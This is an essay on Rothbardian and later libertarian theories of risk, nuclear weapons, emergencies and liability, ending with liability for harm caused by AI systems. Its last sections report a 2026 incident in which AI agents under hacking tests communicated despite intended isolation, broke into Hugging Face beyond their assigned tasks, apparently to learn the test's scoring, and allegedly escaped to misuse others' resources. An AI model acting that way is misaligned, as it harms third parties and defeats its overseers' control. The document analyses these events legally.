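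McCarthy measured the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a harm of ten units is as great a burden as a certain harm of one unit. Small risks therefore need little justification, so the pleasure of a country drive may justify the risk it imposes, but exposing someone to high levels of radiation would normally require her consent. On McCarthy's view, people may not smash a neighbour's gas stove, but they may use proportionate force to stop others from imposing risks they have no right to impose.

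This condemns the man with the six-chamber revolver, but the case is harder if the revolver has a million chambers. A Sunday drive might also give someone who lives by the road a one in a million chance of death, and the driver might enjoy it no more than the other man enjoys his game. McCarthy suggested that the man with the revolver intends to impose the risk, whereas the driver only foresees it.

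Martin Smith answers with two examples. In one, a man whose toaster is broken agrees to play million-to-one roulette on his neighbour because a third person has promised him toast. He doesn't want to endanger her, but playing for toast is hardly better than playing for fun. In the other, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster just to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk of fire. His motive is nasty, but it would be absurd to break his fingers to stop him. Intentions therefore don't seem to explain most of the difference between roulette and making toast.

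A Rothbardian would have to give up a lot to accept McCarthy's theory, under which a benefit to one person can justify infringing another's rights. Rothbard held that nobody can compare costs between people, and that rights hold whatever the consequences. If large benefits can justify small infringements, a Rothbardian can't easily object to the tiny tax in Zwolinski's example, which is levied on billionaires to vaccinate tens of thousands of poor children.

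Another libertarian reply, *The Non-Aggression Principle (i.e., Respecting Liberty) is Necessary and Sufficient for Libertarianism*, also counts every imposed risk as aggression, even if no damage results. It adds that forcibly preventing people from taking risks is aggression too, so the task is to find an unbiased policy for handling the conflict between the two. This condemns Russian roulette without banning cars, but it replaces an absolute prohibition with balancing one person's liberty against another's.

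### Room for ordinary life

The philosopher Eric Mack, whom Sobel lists among the defenders of self-ownership, tried to avoid the dilemma without weakening people's rights. He argued that any sensible account of rights must leave people enough room to exercise them. If a neighbour could forbid a man to start his car in his own drive or grill food in his own garden, the man's ownership would be worth little. Mack concluded that such minor intrusions do not cross a moral boundary, so they need no justification.

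The same reasoning could excuse the small risks that come with driving and cooking. A Rothbardian would give up less by accepting this than by accepting the other middle positions, since Rothbard already let people make a reasonable amount of noise. But ownership and first use alone would then not settle the limits of a person's rights. Someone would have to decide which activities people need to be free to do, and a judge might include driving to work but leave out racing motorbikes.

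Nobody needs the freedom to play Russian roulette on a sleeping guest, so Mack's argument doesn't excuse the man with the revolver. But it doesn't show that he violated the guest's rights either. That would require an explanation of how someone can violate a right without crossing any boundary, and Mack explains only why some boundary crossings are not violations.

Bowen offers a partial explanation, arguing that rights should protect people's wellbeing securely and so depend partly on what could easily have happened. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone may stay there, but it is less secure than one at the bottom of a hole. The sleeper was like the ball on the cone, because the bullet could easily have been in the next chamber. Bowen treats this as a necessary condition for having a right, so it does not by itself determine which risks people may impose.

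### Harm that needs no explaining

Martin Smith thinks the earlier proposals failed because they measured risk only by probability. He suggests asking instead how abnormal it would be for the act to cause harm. Harm is abnormal in his sense if it would need a special explanation beyond the act itself, whether or not it is rare. In a lottery, any particular sequence of numbers is very unlikely, but it needs no special explanation if it comes up.

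If a man making toast started a fire that killed his neighbour, people would ask what had gone wrong. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, something flammable was lying nearby, and he had fallen asleep. If he killed her playing Russian roulette, nobody would ask how it could have happened, even if he had chosen from 100,000 revolvers. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and that one was as normal as any other.

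To make this more exact, Martin Smith ranks possible courses of events by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of a harm is then

rank of the most normal course of events in which the act causes the harm − rank of the most normal course of events in which someone does the act

In Russian roulette, the victim's death is among the most normal outcomes, so the two ranks are equal and the abnormality is zero. The abnormality is high for making toast. He proposes that people have a right that others not do something if the abnormality of its harming them would be below some threshold.

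His test can give different answers when the probabilities are the same. Suppose a man pours poison into a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one in a million chance of injury. In the first version, they all use the water and receive different doses. Most doses are harmless, but the highest make people ill. If one woman falls ill, her illness needs no further explanation. The abnormality is zero for her and for everyone else, so the man has infringed the rights of a million people.

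In the second version, a high fence separates the river from the town, and trespassers face prosecution. The poison is stronger and more likely to hurt anyone who reaches the water, so each person's overall chance of injury is still one in a million. If a woman falls ill now, people will want to know how she got over the fence and why she risked prosecution. If that makes her injury abnormal enough, the man has infringed nobody's rights. Yet the chance that at least one person gets hurt is about 63% in both versions.

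Martin Smith accepts that some people will reject this result, but replies that they cannot condemn both versions by appealing only to individual rights unless they return to a right against every risk. Rothbard might have been sympathetic, since he too thought it mattered whether an injury depended on another person's free choice.

The test also distinguishes a builder who throws bricks into a dark lane from a careful driver. If people walk in the lane and a brick hits one of them, the accident needs no special explanation, whereas a careful driver's crash usually does. Nozick could not easily distinguish the two cases without weighing probabilities or benefits. A Rothbardian could use the test to define an overt act without estimating probabilities, but would then have to let people stop the builder before he hit or frightened anyone.

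Martin Smith's view fits less well with Rothbard's strict liability. Smith suggests that a man whose toaster starts a fire is not fully responsible for his neighbour's death, because things beyond his knowledge and control contributed to it. Rothbard would make him pay in full for the invasion he caused.

Pollution may be a harder case for Martin Smith than his river example suggests. The smoke from a wood stove might give each neighbour a one in a billion chance of cancer. Whether someone gets cancer may depend on which cell a particle happens to damage, much as the result of Russian roulette depends on which chamber holds the bullet. If so, a cancer would need no special explanation, and on Smith's view the owner would infringe his neighbours' rights every time he lit the stove. Smith could also require the harm to be probable. That would permit the stove, but it would also permit Russian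 roulette with a million chambers.

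## Nuclear weapons, reactors and exceptions for catastrophe

Rothbard usually held that owning a dangerous thing wrongs nobody, so the law may not interfere until the owner uses it or threatens to. Nuclear weapons seem to have been an exception. In *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard (1963) called for the world to get rid of them, and he repeated the argument almost word for word in Chapter 25 of *The Ethics of Liberty*.

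Rothbard's argument starts from the limits of self-defence. If Smith robs Jones, Jones may use force to get his property back, but he may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to stop Smith escaping. Rothbard wrote that if Jones kills bystanders and pleads "give me liberty or give me death", his real slogan is "Give me liberty or give them death". The ban on harming innocent people is absolute, even for a man who is starving or trying to save his relatives.

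An archer or a rifleman can choose to shoot only at criminals. Rothbard thought that nobody could use a nuclear weapon, or even an ordinary bomb dropped from an aircraft, that selectively. He allowed one rare exception, where everyone in a vast area is a criminal.

Conservatives had argued that nuclear weapons differ from older ones only in degree. Rothbard replied that the inability to aim them is a difference in kind, and that even a difference in degree matters a great deal when it is measured in human lives. In a footnote, he attacked the conservative writer William F. Buckley for holding that killing millions is no worse than killing one. So Rothbard thought the number of victims affects how bad a crime is. But his test for an overt act doesn't depend on that number, so people must wait just as long to stop a threat whether it endangers one person or millions.

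### Use, threat or possession

Rothbard called using nuclear weapons, or threatening to use them, a crime against humanity. He wrote of the weapons themselves that "their very existence must be condemned", and he called nuclear disarmament the highest political good. He did not say in either text that possessing a nuclear weapon is a crime, or that anyone may use force to take one away.

Rothbard wanted people to press every state to agree to disarm down to the level of police weapons. He ruled out war as a way to achieve this, because states pay for wars by taxing people and almost always kill civilians. A government that bombed another country's missile factory would therefore be an aggressor against its own taxpayers and any innocent people it killed.

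For governments, possessing nuclear weapons is close to threatening people with them. Rothbard noted that the only defence against these weapons was the threat of mutual annihilation, so a state that keeps them as a deterrent is threatening to kill millions of civilians. But he allowed force only against immediate threats, and a government may threaten retaliation for decades. His 1963 essay, published six months after the Cuban missile crisis, describes mass murder on this scale as "now imminent". In *The Ethics of Liberty*, he changed this to "now all too possible", which does not meet his own test for an overt act.

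A collector who keeps a nuclear bomb in his cellar and tells nobody has not threatened anyone. Rothbard points out that nobody could set it off without killing innocent people, but that does not make keeping it a crime. Similarly, a man who secretly cuts a key that fits only his neighbour's front door has no lawful use for it, but under Rothbard's rules he does no wrong by leaving it in a drawer. The most consistent reading is that Rothbard thought it criminal to use nuclear weapons or threaten to, and wanted to abolish them because they were so likely to lead to that crime.

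Mises Wire says it was unusual to support both nuclear disarmament and the right to bear arms, since usually radicals favoured disarmament and conservatives favoured gun rights. Rothbard's followers have disagreed about how the two positions fit together. The Voluntaryist's *From Slingshot to Nukes* quotes Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who wrote the introduction to a later edition of *The Ethics of Liberty*, as opposing any restrictions on private ownership of firearms "or other weapons". Walter Block would ban private nuclear weapons, at least on Earth.

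### Why Block bans bombs and allows reactors

In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Block and Block (2000) judge a weapon by whether anyone could, at least in principle, confine its damage to the guilty. A pistol passes because its owner can aim it, even though he may miss. A hydrogen bomb fails on Earth but might pass somewhere emptier. If Jupiter had 1,000 evenly spaced inhabitants, each could keep an atom bomb in the basement, because each would have about 60 million square kilometres, more than the area of Asia. In a world as crowded as a full telephone booth, the law could ban pistols and perhaps knives.

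They call this the proportionality thesis. If anyone could measure the power of a weapon, W, and the density of population, D, on suitable scales, the most powerful legal weapon might satisfy

W × D = k

for some constant k. A place ten times as crowded would then allow weapons only a tenth as powerful. Block and Block do not claim that anyone can measure these things.

They also consider using hydrogen bombs to blow up a meteor before it hits the Earth. Since this would be a defensive use, they would require the bomb's owner to have a rocket that could deliver it, and they expect the cost to stop most people from keeping a bomb at home. But a billionaire who could afford the rocket would still endanger his neighbours, because the rocket would not protect them if the bomb went off in his home.

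An exploding nuclear power station would also kill people indiscriminately. Block and Block would still allow power stations, along with aircraft and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses, because these are not weapons. They argue that if the law banned everything that might injure innocent people in the worst case, it would have to ban baseball stadiums without roofs, since a home run can break a window.

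This distinction does not depend on risk. Suppose an army stores a vial of smallpox as a weapon, and a vaccine laboratory keeps an identical vial in an identical freezer. The two vials are equally likely to leak, and a leak from either would kill the same number of people, but Block and Block's principle bans the army's vial and allows the laboratory's.

A reactor harms innocent people only if it goes wrong, whereas a bomb in a city harms them if it works as intended. This difference explains why nobody may set off the bomb, but not why a collector may not keep it to look at. Block and Block say he should settle for the empty casing. To justify that, they need to show that keeping the bomb wrongs his neighbours even before it explodes.

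The neighbours might argue that the bomb threatens them. Crooked Timber's *Dad's Nuke* suggests, though its writer is unsure of the argument, that owning a nuclear bomb amounts to brandishing it at everyone in the blast radius. Block and Block similarly hold that if anyone's perception of the bomb counts, it is the neighbours', not the collector's. They compare the neighbours to a man who shoots a stranger running at him with a knife and shouting "Kill!" They call the shooting self-defence, even though the stranger turns out to be an actor rehearsing with a rubber knife.

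Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, object that Block also believes in strict liability, which does not excuse even reasonable mistakes. The point about strict liability is fair, but Block could answer that the actor had committed an assault, as Rothbard defined it. A bomb in a cellar is different, especially if the neighbours don't know it is there.

Fegley and Dominiak also argue that fear would justify banning too much. They imagine a neighbour, Karen, who is as frightened of a semi-automatic rifle as other people are of a bomb. Block can reply that a rifle's owner can aim it. But that is a fact about rifles, and if it decides whether they may be banned, then neither Karen's feelings nor those of the collector's neighbours are relevant. Block and Block had already argued similarly about aircraft, saying that people on the ground are not entitled to treat airliners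 as weapons because no reasonable person would.

### Danger and possession

Alternatively, Block could say that the bomb wrongs the neighbours by endangering them. Block (2023), in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control*, maintains that possessing nuclear weapons in itself violates rights. Fegley and Dominiak (2025), in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, quote his reasons. Block says that he may not swing his arms if there is even a danger of hitting someone's nose, and that a nuclear bomb in a city basement is a "clear and present danger" and therefore imminent.

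This principle is about risk, so it applies to laboratories as well as bombs. Suppose that each year a well-secured bomb has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding, and a virus laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an equally deadly epidemic. The laboratory is a thousand times as dangerous. If danger is the reason for banning the bomb, it is a stronger reason for banning the laboratory, whether or not the laboratory counts as a weapon.

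Block and Block had also considered risk in the original article. They imagined a bomb whose trigger lies a mile from the rest of it, then 100 yards, ten feet and one inch. They noted that a sneeze might set off the bomb if the trigger were very close. They found no exact point at which the law should step in, and left the decision to context and the opinion of a "reasonable man". A sneeze is an accident, so they were considering how likely the bomb was to explode, which they did not do for reactors.

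Fegley and Dominiak think that possession cannot violate rights, because only acts can violate rights, and possession is a status. Acquiring a bomb is an act, but someone can do it in secret, and it is not an imminent attack. Block answered that a kidnapper who merely keeps his victim in the basement is still committing a crime. They replied that the crime was locking the victim up, since otherwise a kidnapper would be acting while asleep or after his death.

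Even if they are right about acts, this does not settle what the neighbours may do, because people may sometimes use force against a danger when nobody is acting at the time. The victim in the basement may break down the door while the kidnapper sleeps, and someone who finds a time bomb beside his house may defuse it weeks after it was planted. In both examples, though, someone has already locked up a victim or set a timer, whereas the collector has done nothing of the kind.

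Fegley and Dominiak also argue that it matters who came first. They think a man who displays a nuclear bomb on an empty planet has acquired some right to keep it when others later settle within its blast radius, as Rothbard's airport acquired a right to make noise. The comparison is not very close, because the airport acquired its right by sending noise over the land, and an unexploded bomb has sent nothing. If keeping the bomb wrongs nobody, the man needs no such right. If it does wrong the settlers, the fact that they agreed to live there would excuse him better than the fact that he arrived first.

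### Lifeboats

Block and Block describe libertarianism as a theory of principle, not consequences, and offer "Justice though the heavens fall" as a motto. Nozick was less definite. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. But in a passage Warren quotes, he said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate these constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

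Rothbard answered a version of this question in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* about lifeboats. A ship is sinking, and more than eight people want the eight places in a lifeboat. Rothbard says the boat's owner may allocate the places however he likes. If the owner has died without leaving any rules, the first eight people to reach the boat own their places, just as settlers own unclaimed land that they farm. Anyone who throws one of them out is an aggressor, even if he would drown without a place.

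Some libertarians thought that property rights cease to exist when a person must violate them or die. Rothbard accused them of confusing what a drowning man should do with what rights the people in the lifeboat have. Perhaps the man should seize a place in the boat, but seizing it would still be a crime. The occupants may use force to keep him out, and a court may punish him afterwards, though the victim or the victim's heirs are free to pardon him.

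The same reasoning applies to larger emergencies. Suppose a reactor will melt down unless an engineer takes a neighbour's lorry to fetch a pump. Taking it without permission is theft, even if it is admirable, and the owner has the right to use force to stop him. If the owner does so, thousands of people may die, but he has violated nobody's rights by keeping his lorry.

Rothbard also doubted that lifeboat cases were a fair test of an ethical theory, because a theory should deal with how people normally live. He pointed out that a parent who can save only one of two drowning children does not refute the principle that parents should save their children. This argument is reasonable for shipwrecks but less convincing for disasters that could kill everyone, since Rothbard himself said that preventing one of them, nuclear war, mattered more than anything else in politics.

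### Saving the world by shooting a Coke machine

Block later defended violating property rights in some emergencies. He thought the violator should still be punished, even though the same person might also deserve public praise. Borer (2010) replied to him in *Risking Aggression*, where one case involves a man who must shoot somebody else's Coke machine to save the world. In a similar scene in the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a soldier shoots a Coca-Cola machine to get change for a telephone call that might prevent a nuclear war.

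For Borer, whether shooting the machine is aggression depends on what its owner wants. An owner who wants to save the world also wants someone to shoot his machine, so shooting it does not violate his rights. If the owner would rather keep the machine, shooting it is aggression. Like Rothbard, Borer denies that anyone can weigh the owner's loss against other people's gains. If the owner is away, the man must guess the owner's wishes and accept punishment if he guesses wrong.

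In practice, this would seldom stop anyone from saving the world, because nearly every owner would agree, and a man who wrongly assumed consent would only have to pay for the Coke machine. The difficulty arises when the owner is present and refuses. Borer warns that if the man may shoot the machine anyway, he may also push the owner aside, then kill him, and finally kill everyone who defends the owner's rights. But someone can think that saving the world justifies breaking a machine without thinking that it justifies killing people, and killing everyone else would defeat the purpose. Borer accepts that the man may not shoot the machine if the owner refuses, and says in a footnote that the non-aggression principle does not imply any ultimate ends, including saving the world.

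Borer also holds that people may risk violating other people's rights. He argues that any action might turn out to violate someone's property rights, so it would be absurd to forbid actions merely because they might. This lets the man shoot the machine without first finding its owner. It would also let someone run a small risk of destroying the world, as long as he accepted punishment if he destroyed it.

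### Catastrophes that are not imminent

Warren describes a less absolute view of rights, in which crossing someone's boundary without consent is wrong unless the person was unable to consent, a moral catastrophe is imminent, or the crossing prevents another crossing. His example of an imminent catastrophe is a Professor Evil who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Warren himself is sceptical about crossing one boundary to prevent the crossing of another, and somewhat sceptical about acting on consent that a person never gave.

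If Professor Evil reaches for the button, people don't need an exception for catastrophe to stop him, because he is attacking everyone and they may defend themselves. Warren therefore thinks that people may kill a mad scientist to save the world, but may not torture an innocent child to save it from Martian blackmailers. The exception matters only when the person whose rights would be violated is not an aggressor, such as the owner of the Coke machine or a professor who has built the device but sincerely promises never to use it.

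It is hard to say when the professor's machine becomes an imminent catastrophe. Pressing a button takes a second, so people who waited for him to reach for it would probably be too late. But if catastrophe is imminent as soon as someone could press the button, it is also imminent when nuclear missiles are ready to launch. The exception would then allow people to use force against governments merely for keeping such missiles, which goes well beyond anything Rothbard proposed.

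Slow disasters cause a different problem. Suppose a factory releases a gas that builds up in the air and does no harm at first. After ten years, nobody will be able to remove it, and after sixty it will kill everyone. If "imminent" means close in time, the exception begins to apply about fifty years too late. If it means that people have one last chance to act, they may close the factory in the tenth year.

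That reading does not help when the danger is uncertain. Suppose a physicist wants to run a useful experiment that has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

but the experiment will probably harm nobody, so it is odd to say that a catastrophe is imminent. If she runs it n times, the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.99^n

which passes 50% on the 69th run. Yet each run is no more dangerous than the first, so if the first was not an imminent catastrophe, neither is the 69th.

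Warren could reply that a 1% chance of killing everyone is high enough for the exception to apply. He would then be relying on a probability threshold, which he refuses to do when he defines aggression. If 1% is not high enough, the exception gives nobody a right to stop the physicist, or an AI developer whose work carries the same risk.

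## Who is liable when an AI system does the harm

Once an AI system has injured someone, it no longer matters how likely or how imminent the injury was. Suppose a farmer buys a crop sprayer that an AI system steers. While he is asleep, it drives through a hedge and covers his neighbour's vegetables with weedkiller. On Rothbard's theory this is an invasion, and whoever committed it owes full damages, however careful they were. But nobody was driving, so the neighbour might blame the farmer who switched the sprayer on, the dealer who sold it, the manufacturer who built it or the company that developed the software.

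### Employers who gave no order

Rothbard rejected vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed. The usual example is an employer who must pay for what an employee did at work, sometimes even if the employer had forbidden it. *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* mentions an 1862 English case in which a court held a bus company liable although it had ordered its driver not to obstruct other vehicles. Rothbard traced the doctrine to medieval law, under which a master answered for his servants, serfs, slaves and wife. He thought its only real justification was that employers have more money than employees.

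Epstein had defended the doctrine by arguing that an employer who gains from his employees' work should also bear the losses it causes. Rothbard replied that employees gain from the wage contract too. Epstein also thought that when a corporation's employee hurts someone, the victim can truthfully say the corporation hurt him. Rothbard answered that only individuals act, not corporations, and that each individual is responsible only for his own actions. He made one exception, for an employer who directed the wrongful act.

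If the sprayer is like an employee, the neighbour will get nothing. The farmer is not liable because the farmer never told the sprayer to enter the vegetable plot, and the software is judgment-proof, meaning it has no money to pay damages.

But Rothbard excused employers because an employee is another person who makes his own choices. If software is not an individual who acts, the farmer has no other wrongdoer to blame. He started a machine that damaged somebody's property, so he would be in the same position as Smith, who had to pay the bystander Brown for a stray bullet.

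### The driver and the carmaker

Rothbard also wanted courts to return to the nineteenth-century rule of privity, under which the buyer of a defective product can sue only the person who sold it to him. Someone whose new watch doesn't work sues the shop, the shop sues the wholesaler, and so on back to the manufacturer. Rothbard extended the rule to car exhaust, holding the car's owner liable and not the manufacturer. He wrote that, for all the manufacturer knows, the owner might drive only in empty country or keep the car to look at.

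In the sprayer case, this rule lets the neighbour sue only the farmer. The farmer can then sue the dealer for selling him a defective machine, and the claim may eventually reach the developer, but only if the contracts along the way allow it and everyone in the chain can pay. If the farmer is bankrupt, the neighbour's best hope is probably to persuade him to sign over his claim against the dealer.

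The remark about what the manufacturer knows is hard to reconcile with strict liability, which is supposed to ignore people's knowledge and intentions. If ignorance excuses a carmaker, a developer who knew that his software sometimes drove through hedges would not have that excuse. The comparison also depends on a driver who decides where to go, but the owner of an AI system may choose only a goal, and how the system pursues it depends largely on how the developer trained it.

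Often the developer keeps the system and runs it on its own or rented computers, while customers send in instructions. Such a developer is more like a taxi firm than a carmaker. Rothbard's rule that a private road owner is liable for fumes drifting off his road suggests another possible defendant, the owner of the data centre. Liability would give him a reason to check what his customers were running. But neither he nor the road owner committed the harmful act himself.

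### Dogs and thistles

Rothbard said little about things that move by themselves. In a footnote to *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, he held owners responsible when their dog howls under a neighbour's window or their cattle wander over his fields, because the animals are domesticated. But he held that landowners are not liable for natural forces on their land, such as a foul swamp, falling rocks, spreading thistles or native wild animals.

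An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, is more like the dog. It can do damage that nobody ordered or expected, and it cannot pay for that damage. On this comparison, the farmer owes his neighbour as much for damage done by his AI agent as he would if his cows had eaten the vegetables.

Under the animal rule, a dog's owner is liable because he owns the dog, even if he did nothing. By the same rule, shareholders who jointly own a company's AI agents would seem to be liable for what the agents do, although they are not liable for what the company's employees do. A bus company that replaced its drivers with software would become liable for crashes that had been the drivers' responsibility. Rothbard did not explain how the rule fits with his view that each person answers only for his own actions.

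Some developers publish their models for anyone to copy and run. Under the animal rule, whoever runs a copy would presumably own it, and the developer would be no more liable for harm it does than a breeder is for harm done by a dog he has sold.

The rule about natural forces will not excuse a developer, because AI systems do not occur naturally. He cannot excuse himself by saying that an escaped system has gone wild, just as a man who breeds wolves and lets them get out cannot blame nature for their being there. The rule better fits a stranger who doesn't know that an escaped system has copied itself onto his computer. He did not put it there, just as a landowner does not plant the thistles that grow in his field.

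### Bringing fault back

Hoppe thought Rothbard had paid too much attention to physical events. In *Property, Causality, and Liability* (2004), he drew on the German philosopher Adolf Reinach to argue that liability requires fault, meaning intent or negligence, as well as causation. If a man jumps out from behind a tree and a car kills him, the driver caused his death but is not liable for it. Nor is a landowner liable if lightning knocks his tree onto a neighbor. Hoppe held that nobody is liable for accidents involving his property, and that people should insure themselves against them.

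He thought Rothbard would probably have agreed, because Rothbard expected everyone to bear the ordinary risks of life. This is doubtful, because one of Hoppe's accidents is a hunter's stray bullet that injures his companion, and Rothbard made Smith pay for a stray bullet. The cases may differ, though, because the companion, unlike Brown, may have accepted the danger by going hunting.

Hoppe also extended liability to people who cause harm indirectly. His examples include an employer who summons a worker along a path, knowing there is a concealed trap on it, and a president whose order to kill passes down through generals and officers to the soldiers who carry it out. He argued that people can acquire property indirectly, as when a man tells his employee to drill on unowned land and comes to own the oil. He saw no reason they could not also commit aggression indirectly.

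Under Hoppe's rule, a farmer who followed the instructions and had no warning would owe nothing. The developer would be liable if he could and should have prevented the accident, for example because the sprayer had crossed hedges in testing. This puts responsibility on the person who knew most about the danger. But if nobody could have foreseen the failure, the neighbour would bear the loss. A court would also have to decide how much testing was enough, which brings back the question of reasonable care that Rothbard wanted to avoid. And the neighbour might have to prove negligence beyond a reasonable doubt when most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

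### Other people as means

In *Causation and Aggression*, Kinsella and Tinsley (2004) went further than Hoppe and wrote that aggression must be intentional. They distinguished action, in which someone uses chosen means to reach an end, from mere behaviour such as a reflex. Floods and cougars cannot murder anyone because they do not act in this sense.

Kinsella and Tinsley mainly wanted to show that one person can commit aggression through another. Rothbard had excused the speaker who urges a crowd to riot, because the rioters have free will. Kinsella and Tinsley imagined a terrorist who sends a letter bomb by courier. The courier freely delivers it and the victim freely opens it, but the terrorist is still the murderer. They cited the ordinary legal rule that another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable.

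In another of their examples, a man uses a remote control to make a tank destroy his neighbour's house. Unknown to him, somebody is hiding inside the tank, watching which buttons he presses and carrying out his commands. They held that the man with the remote control is equally guilty whether or not anyone was inside, because to him the tank was a "black box". By the same reasoning, someone who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers is liable whether or not the agent has a will of its own.

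It does not help the farmer's neighbour. Nobody used the sprayer as a means of invading his land, so on their main argument the damage is like damage from a flood. They soften this in a footnote, calling negligence "partially" intentional and saying it deserves a smaller penalty than a deliberate wrong. But they don't explain how an act can be partly intentional, and a developer who never thought about hedges had no intentions about them.

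A liability rule that depended on intent would favour developers who did not know what their systems would do. Strict liability makes them pay for the harm their systems cause, even when they could not predict it.

### Mortellaro's two tests

Mortellaro (2009), in *Causation and Responsibility*, welcomed Hoppe's requirement of fault and agreed with him about the concealed trap, but thought the later writers had made too many people liable. When one person acts through another, he proposed asking whether the person being used is aware of what he is doing and whether the person using him is necessary to the crime. The courier is unaware, so only the terrorist is liable. A getaway driver is necessary to a bank robbery, so he is liable along with the robbers. Rioters know what they are doing and could riot without the speaker, so the speaker is not liable.

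By the same reasoning, Mortellaro holds that a man who hires a killer is not liable for the murder, since the killer could have committed it without him. Even someone who forces another person to kill, by threatening that person's life, is in his view liable only to the person threatened. He accepts these results for the sake of consistency.

He also rejected what he called Block's Paradox, the idea that acts which invade nobody separately cannot add up to an invasion. Pointing a gun at a blind man does not threaten him if he cannot know about it, and people pull triggers harmlessly at shooting ranges, but pointing a gun at the man and pulling the trigger is murder. Developers therefore could not defend themselves by pointing out that training a model invades nobody and neither does connecting a computer to the internet, because the two together might.

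Mortellaro wrote his tests for human beings. If an AI agent is not aware of what it is doing, it is like the courier, and whoever used it is liable, provided he was at fault. If the agent is aware, its user is liable only if he was necessary to the crime. A developer who runs the agent on his own computers seems to be necessary, because the agent could not act without them. The case is less clear if he published the model years ago and a stranger now runs it. Mortellaro did not think influence was enough for liability, since parents and teachers would then be liable for the crimes of children they had raised or taught.

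Mortellaro and Hoppe disagreed about failed attempts. Hoppe held that a man who puts what he thinks is poison in his wife's tea is liable even if the pharmacist sold him something harmless. Mortellaro replied that there is no harm to repair, just as a thief who steals a ten-dollar copy of a million-dollar painting owes ten dollars in restitution, not a million. On Mortellaro's view, a company whose defences keep out an attacking AI agent would have nothing to recover.

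The requirement of fault also undermines the comparison with dogs. The legal philosopher Frank van Dun argued that a man can be liable when his dog destroys a flowerbed, even if he was not negligent. Mortellaro cited Hoppe against this view, but Rothbard's footnote on dogs and cattle supports it. The later Rothbardians therefore gave up the part of Rothbard's theory that would make it easiest to compensate people for unintended AI harm.

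### Whether hacking is an invasion

Most AI agents have no body, and the harm they do usually reaches its victims through computers. Rothbard's closest test is the one for radio waves, which says that something crossing onto property without the owner being able to sense it is an invasion only if it does harm. A computer's owner cannot see or hear an intruder's commands, so the test, read literally, would treat hacking like radio waves and require the owner to prove actual harm.

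Rothbard's example of a car on someone else's lawn suggests a better answer. Just as the car takes up part of the lawn, an intruder's program takes up memory and processing time that the owner might want. Rothbard also held that disrupting another person's radio broadcasts interferes with his property, although nobody can see the waves. An attack that shuts down a website or deletes files is therefore an invasion.

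An intruder who only reads and copies data is harder to classify, because the owner can still use the original. Rothbard recognised no right to privacy beyond the protection of property and contracts. But a burglar who enters an office and only reads the papers has still trespassed. A hacker does something similar when he makes another person's machine carry out his commands. Visitors to a public website do this too, but they have the owner's permission, which does not extend to logging in with a stolen password.

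### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

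Strict causality is easier to prove here than in a pollution case, because investigators could read the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. Whether there was an invasion depends on how one reads the radio-wave test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said customer data and the service were not affected. If Hugging Face had to prove harm beyond the intrusion itself, it might recover little. If it only had to prove that its machines were used without permission, it would have a good case, though perhaps not for a large sum.

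It would then have to show who was liable. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, said, "The models were told to hack." But OpenAI had not told them to break into another company, so OpenAI would not be liable under Rothbard's rule if the models were like employees.

If the AI systems were like dogs, their owner would be liable, however well it had tried to contain them. If they were like bullets, the people who launched them would be liable, and Hugging Face would have to identify those people, because Rothbard denied that a corporation can act. It is also unclear whether a manager who ordered the test had directed the wrongful act, since he directed the launch but not the break-in that followed.

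Hoppe would ask whether anyone had been negligent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If a court found these allegations proven, the people responsible would be liable under Hoppe's rule. Under Kinsella and Tinsley's account, they would owe at most a reduced amount, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack.

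Under Mortellaro's tests, the agents might count as aware because they recognized that the attack was outside their tasks. That would make them unlike the courier, but OpenAI would still have been necessary to the attack because the agents were running on its systems. OpenAI would be liable if it was also at fault.

An OpenAI spokesman complained that California's lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is no defence under strict liability. It might carry some weight in a negligence dispute, but a danger that the whole industry knows about is also easier to foresee.

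The case would have been harder if the 700 agents had belonged to seventy companies. Rothbard held each wrongdoer liable for all the damage only if they had acted together. Although the agents acted together, the companies would not have. Each company would therefore have owed only for the damage its own agents did, and Hugging Face would have had to prove how much that was.

### California as plaintiff

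California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and by early December there was no news of a ruling. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Rothbard would have dismissed the case because, in his view, only a victim, or someone who has taken over the victim's claim, may sue. He would also have rejected the state's use of its Unfair Competition Law because that law is a statute. The state also relies on the law of public nuisance, which, as Xinhua explains, concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Rothbard denied that a community has rights of its own.

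The state also alleges that OpenAI misled people about safety. Rothbard thought lying should be unlawful only if it broke a contract to transfer property. On his view, paying customers might have a claim if OpenAI broke the terms of sale, but they would have to bring it themselves. Members of the public who merely believed the company's assurances would have no claim.

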